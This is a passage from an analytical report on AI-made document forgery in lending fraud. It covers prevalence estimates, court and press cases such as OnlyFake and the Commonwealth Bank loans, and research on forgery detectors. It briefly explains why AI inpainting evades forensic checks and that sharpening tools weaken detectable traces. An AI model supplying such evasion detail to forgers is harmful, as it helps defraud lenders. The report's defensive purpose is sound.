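Official bodies have better access to fraud cases than any vendor, but they rarely record how a false document was made. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert in November 2024 about deepfakes, media made or altered with AI to look authentic. It said that reports of suspected deepfakes had risen since 2023, often involving false identity documents. The alert asked banks to include a fixed key term in such reports so that staff could find them.

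In principle, that term makes a yearly count possible. FinCEN's review of the 2025 fiscal year, which covers nearly the whole first year after the alert, lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, 1.8 million of them marked as fraud, but has no category for AI. A count of the key term would probably be too low, because it would include only cases where a bank suspected AI and used the term in its report. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce a surge in filings, which would raise the total number of reports even if crime did not change.

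Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, and its partners analysed data from 10 major banks in Operation Claw. AUSTRAC's *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders* reports that they found potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent loans, with falsified or misleading documents a recurring sign. The announcement does not separate documents made with AI from those falsified by other means, such as templates or corrupt accountants. The press estimate of about A$4 billion in exposure at the five biggest lenders since Commonwealth Bank went to the police in February 2026 does not separate them either. PYMNTS's *AI Cracked the Mortgage Verification System* reported that Simone Constant, a commissioner at the financial regulator ASIC, wrote in May that the AI fraud threat was "here now", but her warning does not show how common AI-made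 forgeries are.

The credit bureau Equifax estimates that Australian lenders stopped more than A$1.5 billion of fraudulent credit applications in 2025. Martin's *AI-fuelled first‑party fraud surges as lenders fight $1.5bn battle* lists easy-to-use AI tools among the causes. Mortgage Professional's *Lenders stop $1.5bn in suspected fraud attempts* reports that credit-related fraud listings rose 11.1 percent, while mortgage enquiries rose 12.3 percent and demand for unsecured credit rose 6 percent over the same period. Fraud therefore grew at roughly the same pace as applications, so the rate per application may hardly have changed. If AI-made forgeries multiplied that year, either they started from a very small base, or they replaced older kinds of forgery, or lenders missed them.

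The causes behind American mortgage figures are also in doubt. Two trade articles from November 2026 report a rise in mortgage fraud risk. *Mortgage fraud risk rises again as new category takes top spot* (Sexton, 2026) links it to elevated interest rates, while *A new category leads mortgage fraud risk gains in Q3* (Baynes, 2026) links it to maturing AI. *Loan Fraud Up a Staggering 407%* (National Mortgage Professional, 2025) is a more extreme example. Its subheading attributes the rise partly to AI, but the rise was from 14 to 71 complaints a month to the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. The complaints were about mortgage scams, not false documents that borrowers send to lenders.

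### What range is defensible

The evidence suggests that about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 of the financial documents US lenders receive are wholly AI-generated. The low end takes Inscribe's flag rate of 0.1 percent at face value. The high end assumes either that the software catches only a tenth of these documents, or that the flag rate is really about 0.5 percent, as the template comparison allows, and the software catches half. The share could be below this range for lenders outside Inscribe's network.

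The range is much wider for all AI-made forgeries, including edited documents. The lower bound is the same, but the upper bound could be several percent, because nobody knows how many of the altered documents that Inscribe flags involved AI, or how many altered documents it misses. The Australian poll cannot resolve this uncertainty because its 18 percent figure includes both honest and dishonest uses and counts people, who may each submit several documents.

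A lender could measure its own rate of false documents without a detector by asking the issuing banks to confirm a random sample of the statements it has already accepted. In a sample of 1,000, a true rate of 6 percent would produce about 60 false statements, give or take 15. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one, or quite possibly none, so measuring it would take tens of thousands of checks. The lender would learn which statements were false, but not which of those AI had helped to make.

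## What AI added in known lending and investment frauds

Individual cases can show whether AI made a difference to a fraud, which frequency figures can't. The test is whether the fraud would have failed without a generative model. It also helps to identify what simple check would have exposed it. If one phone call would have been enough, the failure to make that call mattered more than the quality of the forgery.

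Court papers are an imperfect guide to whether a fraudster used AI. Prosecutors have to prove that a document was false and that the defendant knew it, but they rarely need to prove which software made it, so an indictment that never mentions AI is only weak evidence that nobody used any. The date of a forgery is stronger evidence. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and image models that could draw a convincing page of text followed in 2025, so neither could have been used to forge a bank statement in 2019. Investigations take years, and most of the frauds below began long before the current models existed.

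| Case | False papers | Who relied on them | Latest known outcome | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank home loans | Business accounts, invoices | The bank | Under investigation | Reported by unnamed sources |
| Alleged "Penthouse Syndicate" | Financial records, stolen identities | NAB and other banks | 35 people charged | None known |
| OnlyFake | Images of identity documents | Banks, crypto exchanges | Guilty plea, freed after a year | Probably portraits and signatures |
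| Two Minnesota billing frauds | Client notes and records | Health insurers | Six guilty pleas | ChatGPT, according to prosecutors |
| Brahmbhatt's companies | Invoices, customer emails | Private lenders | Lenders' claims, which he disputes | None known |
| GameOn | Bank statements, audit reports | Investors | Two people indicted | None known |
| Topolewski | Loan applications | Seven financial institutions | 78 months in prison | None known |
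| Kalder | Revenue and customer figures | Start-up investors | Founder charged | None known |
| Smerling | Investors' commitments | Banks | Guilty plea | Too early for ChatGPT |

### Commonwealth Bank's suspect home loans

In February 2026 the Australian Financial Review reported that Commonwealth Bank had referred itself to the police and the corporate regulator over about A$1 billion of home loans. According to MPA's *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*, the newspaper said the bank's review had found possibly doctored applications, including AI-generated ones. The suspect loans make up about 0.16 percent of the bank's A$611 billion housing portfolio.

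Richardson's *Big banks, AUSTRAC race to uncover $1 billion AI-driven mortgage fraud scams* gives the most detailed public description of the method. Unnamed sources said most of the applicants posed as small business owners and used AI to falsify accounts, profits or invoices. Accountants who were allegedly part of the scheme then signed off the figures, and the applicants obtained mortgages based on income from shell businesses, which exist on paper but do no real trade.

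The evidence that AI was used therefore consists of what unnamed people told two newspapers. The bank's spokesperson mentioned only criminals who "actively evolve their methods". Chief executive Matt Comyn told a parliamentary hearing in November that technology was "increasingly playing a role" in cyber attacks, scams and fraud (Ell, 2026, *CBA CEO pushes back on broker blame in mortgage fraud debate*). In that remark, he did not say how many of the suspect loans involved AI-made papers, or whether AI wrote whole documents or changed a few numbers.

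The first known warnings came from people. Commonwealth Bank received a complaint through its whistleblower service in February 2025 and more over the rest of that year, before it went to the police. Walsh reports in *Commonwealth Bank investigates suspected AI home loan fraud* that the bank also began examining its own loans after the alleged fraud on its rival NAB. Some banks now look for signs of AI in the technical records of submitted files, and for separate applications that share formatting or came from the same internet address. These methods may also have contributed, since Richardson could not establish how Commonwealth Bank concluded that the fraud might be organised.

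A later employment case shows a little of how loans can pass without much checking. Sellers (2026), in *'Lazy to verify'*, reports that a senior Commonwealth Bank lender lost an unfair dismissal claim that involved whistleblower tips and secret WeChat messages. The case may be unrelated to the A$1 billion.

#### Loans that are being repaid

The suspect loans had produced no bad debts when Richardson wrote. The borrowers were making their payments, and the bank held homes as security. They are a different kind of dishonest borrower from the one in the earlier invented example, who cost the lender $6,000.

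One possible explanation is that some borrowers had money but could not show where it came from. AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said that suspicious borrowers used shell companies, fake invoices and falsified payslips to hide the source of their funds, according to MPA's *AUSTRAC refers hundreds over alleged mortgage fraud*. Thomas also described a "strong link" with money from China and elsewhere in the region. AUSTRAC found cases where offshore or third-party money completed the purchase and paid the instalments. These findings cover ten banks, so they may not describe Commonwealth Bank's loans. If they do, the forgeries disguised the origin of money, and a good repayment record would be weak evidence that the papers were true. Not every such loan necessarily involves crime beyond the application. AUSTRAC did not find evidence of widespread money laundering, and Comyn said in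 August that the bank had found none by professional launderers.

#### Would the loans have gone through without AI?

Most of these frauds would probably have succeeded without AI. An accountant willing to sign false accounts can write them in a spreadsheet, and the lender relies on the signature more than on the document. AI may have saved time on the invoices, and perhaps allowed the same group to support more applications.

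Richardson says producing the paperwork is often easier than making the bank account match it, because regular salary or business income should appear as deposits. Fraudsters may move the same money around several accounts so that each seems to receive regular income. This takes cash and patience, and a generative model cannot supply the deposits. The resulting bank statement is genuine and unaltered but gives a false impression of the customer's income, and a lender that got its data straight from the bank would see the same staged deposits.

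Tax records are harder to falsify cheaply. Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe* (2026) reports that Australia's banking associations want access to verified data from the tax office. Someone could file a tax return that matches a false income, but they would then owe tax on that income. At Australia's 25 percent tax rate for small companies, A$200,000 of invented profit would cost A$50,000 a year.

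A bank can also run a cheap check on data it already holds by counting how many doubtful applications come through the same accountant or broker. Operation Claw looked at 2,000 customers linked to 20 such referrers, and that group alone may account for hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans. Walsh gives the similar example of a broker who suddenly submits three times as many applications. Neither check requires deciding whether a particular invoice is genuine. A ring that spread its business over several banks would be harder for each one to spot, which is one reason the banks pooled their data.

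Fraud counts can mislead because large brokers will arrange more fraudulent loans simply by arranging more loans. ANZ's chief executive told the November hearing that most of the mortgage fraud in his bank's review came through brokers. Ell reports that brokers arranged 81.6 percent of new Australian home loans in the June quarter, so "most" might be no more than their share. As a hypothetical example, if brokers arranged 80 percent of loans and 80 percent of the fraudulent ones, their loans would be no riskier than the rest. If they arranged 80 percent of loans but 90 percent of the fraudulent ones, a broker's loan would be 2.25 times as likely to be fraudulent as a loan made directly by the bank.

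### The alleged fraud on NAB

National Australia Bank (NAB) allegedly lost about A$150 million to a group known as the Penthouse Syndicate. According to MPA, nobody has suggested that the group was behind the Commonwealth Bank loans. The two cases are still useful to compare because press accounts mention AI in one but apparently not in the other.

The police investigation began with loans taken out under stolen identities for luxury cars that did not exist. The Adviser, a trade publication, reports that investigators then found the same network behind personal, business and home loans at several large institutions. Police now allege that the network took more than A$250 million, and the New South Wales Crime Commission has frozen around A$95 million in property, cash, cars and luxury goods.

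Tchetchenian (2026) reports in *Alleged mortgage fraud network faces fresh criminal charges* that 35 people have now been charged. On 25 November police arrested a man and a woman who allegedly used falsified financial records to get home loans and put some of the proceeds into property and gold bullion.

Several of the accused worked inside the system that was supposed to catch such records. Police accuse a former senior business banking manager at NAB of helping the group obtain around $10 million in business loans, according to Australian Broker's *Former mortgage broker turned NAB manager charged over alleged $150m fraud ring*. The Adviser reports that a former NAB and Commonwealth Bank employee who became a mortgage broker faces 89 charges, and police have also arrested accountants. In a public statement, NAB (2026) blamed organised crime and "corrupt professional facilitators" and did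 not mention AI.

If the allegations are true, the fraud would probably have worked without AI. When the person who reviews a file wants the loan to go through, a forged payslip only has to look acceptable to anyone who opens the file later. Better forgeries might delay discovery, but the loan is paid out because the reviewer approves it. The bank could have checked the car loans by inspecting the vehicles or asking the registration authority whether they existed. For the business loans, someone the manager had not chosen could have contacted the customers. These checks would have taken only some staff time, while software that examines fonts would have produced a warning for the same manager to dismiss.

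### OnlyFake's identity images

OnlyFake was a website that sold pictures of fake identity documents. A customer chose a document type, entered a name and address, uploaded a photo and received the picture in under a minute, according to Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*. The picture could look like a scan or a phone photo of a card lying on a table.

OnlyFake offered images of fake driving licences for all fifty states, American passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Customers made roughly 10,000 or more images on the site and could buy packages of up to 1,000. The department was concerned about banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that accept such images as KYC evidence.

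OnlyFake came to wide attention in February 2024, when Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media bought a fake British passport from it and used the passport to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, on the first attempt. Undercover FBI agents bought five documents in May and June. Romania extradited the site's operator, Yurii Nazarenko, in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty on 26 February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but on 26 June the judge sentenced him to the year he had already served, as Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports. By November he was free and living in Asia.

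The 10,000 figure may be too low. At the advertised price of $15 each, 10,000 images would bring in $150,000, while the forfeited $1.2 million would correspond to 80,000. Sales of other products, or a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency customers paid with, might explain part of the gap.

#### Templates or a model?

Press coverage routinely calls OnlyFake an AI service. Brush (2026), in *'OnlyFake' Website Operator Cops To $1.2M ID Fraud Scheme*, refers to prosecutors' account of an "artificial intelligence-driven" website, though the phrase may be Brush's own. The Justice Department's announcement, which summarises the charging documents and court proceedings, mentions neither AI nor templates, and its word "generate" could fit either.

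The claim that OnlyFake used AI to make its documents started with the seller. In 2024, 404 Media reported that the site advertised "neural networks" and generators that could make up to 20,000 documents a day, hundreds at a time from a spreadsheet. Indra (2025), in *Chasing OnlyFake*, traced the operator's posts on more than 35 Russian-language forums and found an ordinary template business, active from early 2021 under another name. Indra found little evidence that AI made the documents. AI seems to have supplied portraits and signatures, and the rest of the AI claim seems to have been advertising. Indra works for Resistant AI, a document-checking firm with little to gain from playing down AI's part in a famous case.

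Nazarenko has since described the same sequence. At first he edited passports by hand in Photoshop, and one good document could take up to a week. He then made templates, and later a website that filled them in automatically. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) recounts that he added generative AI once it became widely available. Most of the labour savings therefore came before generative AI.

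The business existed before it used AI, so it would not have failed without it. But AI-generated portraits may have mattered for bulk orders. A template can produce 1,000 cards with different names from a spreadsheet, but each card still needs a different face. Without a model to generate faces that belong to nobody, the customer has to collect 1,000 photographs, which probably come from real people and may be found online. AI therefore helped the business scale, though less than the label "AI-generated IDs" suggests.

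Firms can check this cheaply by asking the issuing authority, where it allows this, whether a document with that number, name and date of birth exists. An invented identity would fail, but a stolen one would pass unless the firm also compared the applicant's face with the photograph on file.

### ChatGPT and the Minnesota client notes

The clearest official evidence of AI-made forgery comes from fraud on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The insurers asked the party that had received the money for documents to support its claims, as a lender's auditor does when reviewing a borrowing base.

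Anthony Jefferson and Lester Brown lived in Philadelphia and set up businesses in Minneapolis that claimed to help disabled people find and keep housing. They recruited clients at homeless shelters and subsidised housing, and billed for services they did not provide. *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026), a Justice Department announcement republished by the IRS, puts the theft at about $3.5 million for around 230 clients. When insurers asked for supporting documents, the two men invented emails about the clients and used ChatGPT to write false client notes.

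Both pleaded guilty to wire fraud on 9 February 2026. FOX 9's *'Fraud tourists' plead guilty to Minnesota Medicaid scheme* reports that Brown's plea deal calls for three and a half to four and a half years in prison, and that the judge left both men free until sentencing. The state had stopped paying them in summer 2025 and referred them to the police.

In a second, similar case, four men who ran a company called Brilliant Minds Services stole about $2.2 million by billing for roughly 350 people. When insurers asked for proof, the men used ChatGPT to fabricate records. They pleaded guilty in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*.

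The dates strongly suggest that AI was not needed to get the money in the first place. Jefferson and Brown began billing in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, and the four men began that April. The programme paid based on claims, and the forged notes came later, when someone asked questions.

AI may have helped the men keep the fraud going. If an insurer asked for one note a week for each of 230 clients over a year, a person would have to invent nearly 12,000 notes, which would take about 1,000 hours at five minutes each. With a language model, the work might take an afternoon. Demanding records used to work partly because a dishonest provider had to write notes that an honest one already had. The announcements don't give the number of notes the men produced or show whether any insurer accepted them and kept paying, so the size of this effect is unknown.

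An insurer could have checked the bills cheaply by contacting a few clients. The men provided no services to the people they billed for, so even a small sample should have raised doubts. Some clients would have been hard to reach, given where the men had found them, but an insurer needs only a handful of answers, which come from the clients rather than the provider.

### Frauds with no known use of AI

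Two of the remaining five cases involved alleged forgeries of documents that lenders and investors rely on heavily. One involved invoices, and the other involved bank statements and audit reports.

Bankim Brahmbhatt's telecom companies borrowed against receivables. Their lenders are pursuing more than $500 million and allege that the companies forged both invoices and emails in which customers seemed to confirm them. Brahmbhatt disputes this. The lenders say some of the emails came from web addresses resembling those of real telecom companies. Such an address costs a few dollars to register, and an email confirming a debt may be two sentences long, so a language model would have saved very little work. A simple check was to contact the customer through an address the lender had found itself. The collapses of First Brands, an American car-parts maker, and Market Financial Solutions, a British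 property lender, raised related questions about whether lenders' collateral was real and whether others had a claim on it.

#### GameOn and the envelope at the bank

GameOn was a San Francisco chatbot company that raised more than $60 million. In January 2025 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of its founder, Alexander Beckman, and his wife, the lawyer Valerie Lau Beckman. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of San Francisco Technology Company And Attorney Indicted* describes the allegations. The law presumes both defendants innocent.

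Prosecutors allege that Beckman distributed more than a dozen fake bank statements and two fake audit reports under the names of real accounting firms, one of them a Big Four firm. They say his wife obtained genuine audit reports from the venture capital firm where she worked, that he used them as models for the forgeries, and that she emailed one of the fakes to an investor's representative. He also allegedly used the names of at least seven real people, including two bank employees, without their permission.

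In June 2024 Lau allegedly took a false bank statement to a bank branch in San Francisco and asked an employee to keep it in an envelope for Beckman. The statement gave the company's balance as more than $13 million, when the true balance was $25.93. Beckman allegedly collected the envelope later that day, accompanied by a GameOn director who represented a major investor.

The director saw a bank statement come from a bank, in the bank's building. This looked like source verification, but the statement had reached the bank through the founder's side. The director could have asked for a bank employee to look up the balance and print it while they waited. Beckman would have had to authorise that, and a refusal would have been informative. One call to the accounting firm, on a number taken from its own website, would have been enough to check the audit reports.

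The alleged scheme began in September 2018, when no image model could have produced these documents. According to prosecutors, the alleged forger started from real reports. With a current model, a forger might not need to find a real report, but this would save little effort because audit reports on listed companies are public.

#### Topolewski's construction companies

Gary Topolewski obtained more than $39 million from seven financial institutions over nearly ten years. He told them in loan applications that his companies needed the money for earth-moving equipment and working capital. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced in $39M Bank Fraud Scheme* (2026) describes how he used aliases, a stolen identity and company names that resembled those of established construction firms. He spent some of the money on property and used new loans to pay down old ones, which kept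 the earlier lenders satisfied. He pleaded guilty in December 2025, received a 78-month prison sentence, and must pay over $19.4 million in restitution and forfeit $21.8 million.

When an applicant's name resembled that of an established firm, a lender could easily have called that firm on a number it had found independently and asked whether the two were connected.

The lender could have tested the loan's stated purpose by asking the equipment seller whether anyone was buying a machine. Paying an established seller directly, after checking that it was independent of the borrower, would have made the money harder to divert.

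AI would not have changed much here. The scheme lasted almost a decade, and most of it predated useful generative models. Repaying old loans with new ones probably protected the scheme more than the quality of its documents did, because lenders seldom re-examine the documents behind a loan that is up to date.

#### Kalder and Smerling

The Kalder and Smerling cases involved simpler claims. In January 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Kalder, a financial technology start-up, with misleading investors by inflating its revenue and its list of customers. The charges remain allegations. Anyone can overstate revenue with a spreadsheet, and an investor can check a customer list by calling some of the brands on it.

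Elliot Smerling, a private equity manager in Florida, pleaded guilty to borrowing from banks with forged documents from supposed investors in his funds. In loans of this kind, banks lend against investors' promises to pay money into a fund when the manager asks for it. The authorities arrested him in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A bank could have exposed the fraud by contacting one of the named investors, at an address it had found independently, to ask whether the promise was real.

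### Where cheap forgery matters most

None of these frauds clearly depended on AI, and the sums involved help explain why. GameOn's alleged forgeries included at least 15 bank statements and audit reports, and the company raised more than $60 million. That is about $4 million per document, although investors presumably had other reasons to invest as well. If a skilled forger needed a week for each document and valued that week at $2,000, the forgery would still be worth the time, so a tool that cut the work to a minute would barely change the decision.

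The same week of work would use up a fifth of the money for someone who wants only a $10,000 personal loan, before counting the risk of being caught and the need to repay the loan. The ordinary borrowers EY describes, who alter a payslip to get a bigger loan, are in a similar position because they may benefit, but too little to justify hiring a forger.

AI should therefore help most with frauds that involve many small payments and many documents, and least with the multimillion-dollar frauds common in court announcements. OnlyFake and the Minnesota notes fit this pattern. OnlyFake sold images for about $15 each, and the notes supported claims for hundreds of clients, worth about $15,000 per client in the first Minnesota case and $6,300 in the second.

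The public record of fraud cases probably understates AI's contribution. Prosecutors are less likely to pursue a single borrower who altered a payslip than a large fraud, and many such borrowers keep repaying their loans, so their lenders may never look at the file again. The record is still fairly good evidence about large frauds, in which forgers managed for years without generative models and lenders could have caught them by checking with a third party.

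## Judging a document by its appearance

Someone reading a payslip may notice a digit in a slightly different font, a column out of line or a patch of paper that looks too smooth. Software can look for similar flaws that people can't see. Both checks work only if the forger's change has left a mark on the page.

A camera's sensor and processing leave a faint grain, or noise, across a photo. A patch from another photo has different grain, so software can map the grain and pick out a region that doesn't fit. JPEG compression, which stores an image in small square blocks and discards fine detail, can also expose a pasted patch, because the patch may have a different compression history from the blocks around it. A forger who copies a digit from elsewhere on the page leaves two identical patches. Generative models also leave artefacts, such as regular patterns from enlarging a small image into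 a big one.

Inpainting leaves no obvious compression seam because the model creates new pixels instead of importing compressed ones. Wu and colleagues add that it draws a new digit, so there is no duplicate to find, and that the grain it generates closely matches the surroundings. The generator may leave its own artefacts, but only in a tiny area. In their forgeries, the altered field covered a median of 0.92 percent of the image, so software that judges the whole image processes almost entirely genuine pixels.

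Das and colleagues note that AI edits can leave local irregularities in an image's noise, though careful reprinting and lamination may hide them. Running a finished forgery through an AI photo sharpener also weakens these traces.

### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors give each document a score, and the user chooses a cut-off above which a document counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine documents. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs with the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of forgeries caught against the false positive rate, which is the share of genuine documents flagged.

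The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen forgery scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine document. Suppose three forgeries score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three genuine documents score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The forgery has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC does not depend on how common forgeries are, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform at a lender. It also counts performance at cut-offs that flag too many honest customers for any lender to use.

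### Small edits by AI

In February 2026, Wu and colleagues published AIForge-Doc, a collection of 4,061 AI-forged receipts and forms in several languages. An image model had changed one field in each, such as a price, date or telephone number. The team inspected every result and discarded the garbled ones, as a careful forger would.

They then tested three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine images:

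| Detector | What it is | AUC on AI edits | AUC its developers reported on older forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | General image-forgery detector that uses camera noise | 0.751 | 0.96 |
| DocTamper | Detector trained on conventionally altered documents | 0.563 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose AI model, prompted to act as a forensic analyst | 0.509 | Not applicable |

GPT-4o's result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. It was already an old model by then, so newer ones may do better.

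AI editing is not the only reason for the other two declines. TruFor's 0.96 came from ordinary photographs, and DocTamper's 0.98 from images like those in its training data. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested DocTamper on conventional forgeries from other sources, and it failed on many of those too. The F1 score used in the tests runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software marks genuine pixels as altered or misses altered ones. DocTamper scored 0.914 on documents like those in its training data and 0.045 on a set of altered receipts. A lender whose documents differ from the training data could therefore get poor results even on forgeries made in Photoshop.

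TruFor's results also depended on which tool made the forgery. Its AUC was 0.778 on edits by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.521 on edits by Ideogram v2, though the Ideogram sample had only 85 images. TruFor was better at locating edits than at deciding whether a document contained one. Within a forged image, it ranked altered pixels above genuine ones with an AUC of 0.916, so the edits had left detectable traces.

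Only two of the seven editing tools that Wu and colleagues considered made usable forgeries. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 failed, apparently because the requests fell back to an older model. By April, GPT-Image-2 could make usable ones. Scam AI lists a successor collection, AIForge-Doc v2, with 3,066 forgeries made by GPT-Image-2. In the accompanying tests, no detection software exceeded an AUC of 0.599.

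People choosing between paired images were right 50.1 percent of the time, no better than chance, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. The success rate on this task is on nearly the same scale as the AUC, so people scored about 0.50 against at most 0.60 for software. They also had an advantage that a lender lacks, which is a second version of the document to compare. GPT-Image-2 could not reliably recognise its own work either, and judged nearly 85 percent of the fakes genuine.

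Like the underwriter study by Ren and colleagues, both AIForge-Doc collections and *DocForge-Bench* have authors at Scam.ai, which sells detection products and so benefits from evidence that unaided people and free software fail. Scam.ai has published the AIForge-Doc images, so others can check the results. But the detectors in these tests were research software or general-purpose AI models, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products, including Scam.ai's own.

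### Documents compared with photographs

Researchers at Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, Baidu and Tsinghua University reached a similar conclusion with a more controlled test. Their paper, *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), introduced a collection called AIGDoc in September. For a pilot, they had the same AI models recreate 545 photos of documents, such as receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 ordinary photos. They used the same settings for every image and saved all the results in the same format, so any difference in detection should come mostly from the subject of the photo.

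Each detector's cut-off was set so that it wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine images. The best of the six detectors, DDA, caught 72.7 percent of the recreated ordinary photos but only 59.4 percent of the recreated documents. All six had a lower AUC on documents than on photos, by an average of about 7 points on a 100-point scale.

One reason is that most of a page is blank. An AI copy differs from the original mainly around letters, table lines and stamps, but many detectors process only a square from the centre of the image, which may contain little text. DDA caught 44.6 percent of the fakes when the researchers gave it patches without text, and 63.1 percent when the patches were full of text.

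Developers can improve a detector with little effort by having it examine the part of the page with the most text. When Fu and colleagues made this change to their own detector, its average accuracy on a larger test rose from 69.5 to 79.1 percent, although they had still trained it only on ordinary photos.

The pilot tested recreated images, in which the AI model had processed every pixel. Detection rates will probably be lower for an edit that changes one salary figure and leaves the rest of the payslip untouched.

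### A cut-off in the wrong place

A detector can score forgeries higher than genuine documents and still be almost useless if its cut-off is wrong for the documents being checked. Zhao and colleagues ran 14 published detectors, without adapting them, on eight collections of altered documents and other images containing text. They note that the collections predate current generative editing, so the results mainly show how well the detectors work on older forgeries.

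Many detectors were fairly good at ranking altered pixels above genuine ones. TruFor's AUC was above 0.76 on most of the collections. But on six of the eight collections, no detector reached an F1 score of 0.3 at the standard cut-off of 0.5.

Detectors of altered images work poorly on documents mainly because a forger needs to change so little. Developers usually train these detectors on photos in which 10 to 30 percent of the pixels are altered, but in four of the document collections the typical share was below 1 percent. TruFor, one of these detectors, marked roughly 15 to 25 percent of the pixels in these documents as altered. If it marks 20 percent and only 0.5 percent are altered, at least 39 of every 40 marked pixels are genuine, even if it finds the whole forgery.

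Resetting the cut-off helps in some cases. Zhao and colleagues chose a new one using up to 200 sample documents, and in the successful cases this closed 39 to 55 percent of the gap between the score at the standard cut-off and the best possible score. In one case, F1 rose from 0.104 to 0.255 with ten sample images and to 0.319 with 200, which is still poor.

The researchers tried changing the cut-off on eight of 112 combinations of detector and collection, most of them chosen because they seemed likely to benefit. Where the standard cut-off already worked well, changing it made the results worse. They measured only how well the software locates altered pixels, and left for later whether to flag a document at all, which is what lenders care about most.

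Fu and colleagues found the same problem in whole-image detectors. To pass 95 percent of genuine images, the cut-off for one detector had to be 0.779 on blank areas and 0.214 on areas dense with text. A lender that buys detection software should therefore have the vendor set the cut-off using the kinds of document the lender handles, with separate cut-offs for bank statements and photographed receipts.

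### People judging receipts

In the AIForge-Doc v2 test, people could not tell an edited image from a genuine one. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, tested people on images that a model had generated from scratch and found that they were also too suspicious of genuine documents. Its 136 volunteers, who had no forensic training, each judged 20 images of the kind that people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, half of them genuine and half AI-generated.

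Overall, the volunteers wrongly called 35.8 percent of genuine images synthetic and missed 34.6 percent of the synthetic ones. Receipts and similar papers had the highest rate of false alarms, with genuine ones called synthetic in 51.3 percent of 119 judgements. The volunteers missed 29.1 percent of the synthetic ones, among the lowest miss rates for any category. So they caught many of the fake receipts partly because they distrusted receipts in general.

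Genuine receipts passed 48.7 percent of the time and synthetic ones 29.1 percent, so passing multiplies the odds that a receipt is genuine by only about 1.7.

These percentages are uncertain. The study had only 20 genuine receipts and lists, and the margin of error around the 51.3 percent figure runs from about 42 to 60 percent. The volunteers also knew that some images might be synthetic and could not zoom in. A loan processor who expects mostly honest customers would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more fakes.

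Detection depended more on the image generator than on the type of evidence. Volunteers spotted 93 percent of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 percent of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and 52.5 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Slower answers were less accurate, at 60.6 percent for the slowest fifth and 72 percent for the fastest, probably because people spent longest on the images they couldn't decide about.

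Professional experience may not help much in judging a document's appearance either. Underwriters reported visual oddities to Ren and colleagues, but none of those oddities came from an actual edit.

### Few forgeries, many false alarms

Even the best detector in the AIGDoc pilot would give a lender mostly false alarms, because forgeries of this kind are rare. Suppose that 1 document in 1,000 is AI-generated, roughly the rate at which Inscribe's software flags them. In 100,000 documents there would be 100 fakes and 99,900 genuine documents. A detector that catches 59 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine documents would produce:

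| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fakes | 59 | 41 |
| 99,900 genuine documents | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only about 1 in 86 flagged documents would be fake. Staff would have to clear 4,995 genuine documents to find 59 forgeries, and another 41 forgeries would still get through. If 1 document in 100 were fake, which is the top of the plausible range, about 1 in 9 flagged documents would be fake.

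The volunteers in the study by Tan and colleagues would do far worse. If they judged a lender's documents as accurately as they judged receipts, they would flag 71 of the 100 fakes but also more than 51,000 genuine documents.

The same detector is more useful to a lender where forgeries are common. Suppose a lender already suspects a broker, and 100 of the broker's 1,000 documents are fake. The detector would flag 59 fakes and 45 genuine documents, so most of the flagged documents would be fake. Software that is useless for screening every applicant may therefore help in an investigation.

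The other way to improve the results is to reduce false alarms. If 1 document in 1,000 is fake and the detector still catches 59 percent of the fakes, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.06 percent for half of its flags to be right. Reaching that rate would require a much stricter cut-off, which would also catch fewer fakes. Fu and colleagues do not report how many it would catch at that rate, and neither do the reports on the other tests.

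General-purpose AI models seem better at avoiding false alarms. Tan and colleagues showed the 200 genuine images to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL, and none of the models called any image synthetic. But with only 200 images tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or about 1,500 false alarms in 100,000 genuine documents. Showing that the rate is below 0.06 percent would take about 5,000 genuine documents without one false alarm.

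The models' caution also led them to miss many synthetic images. Gemini 3 Flash, the most sensitive, caught 58 percent of them. On images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the four models caught an average of only 5.9 percent.

### Detectors trained on documents

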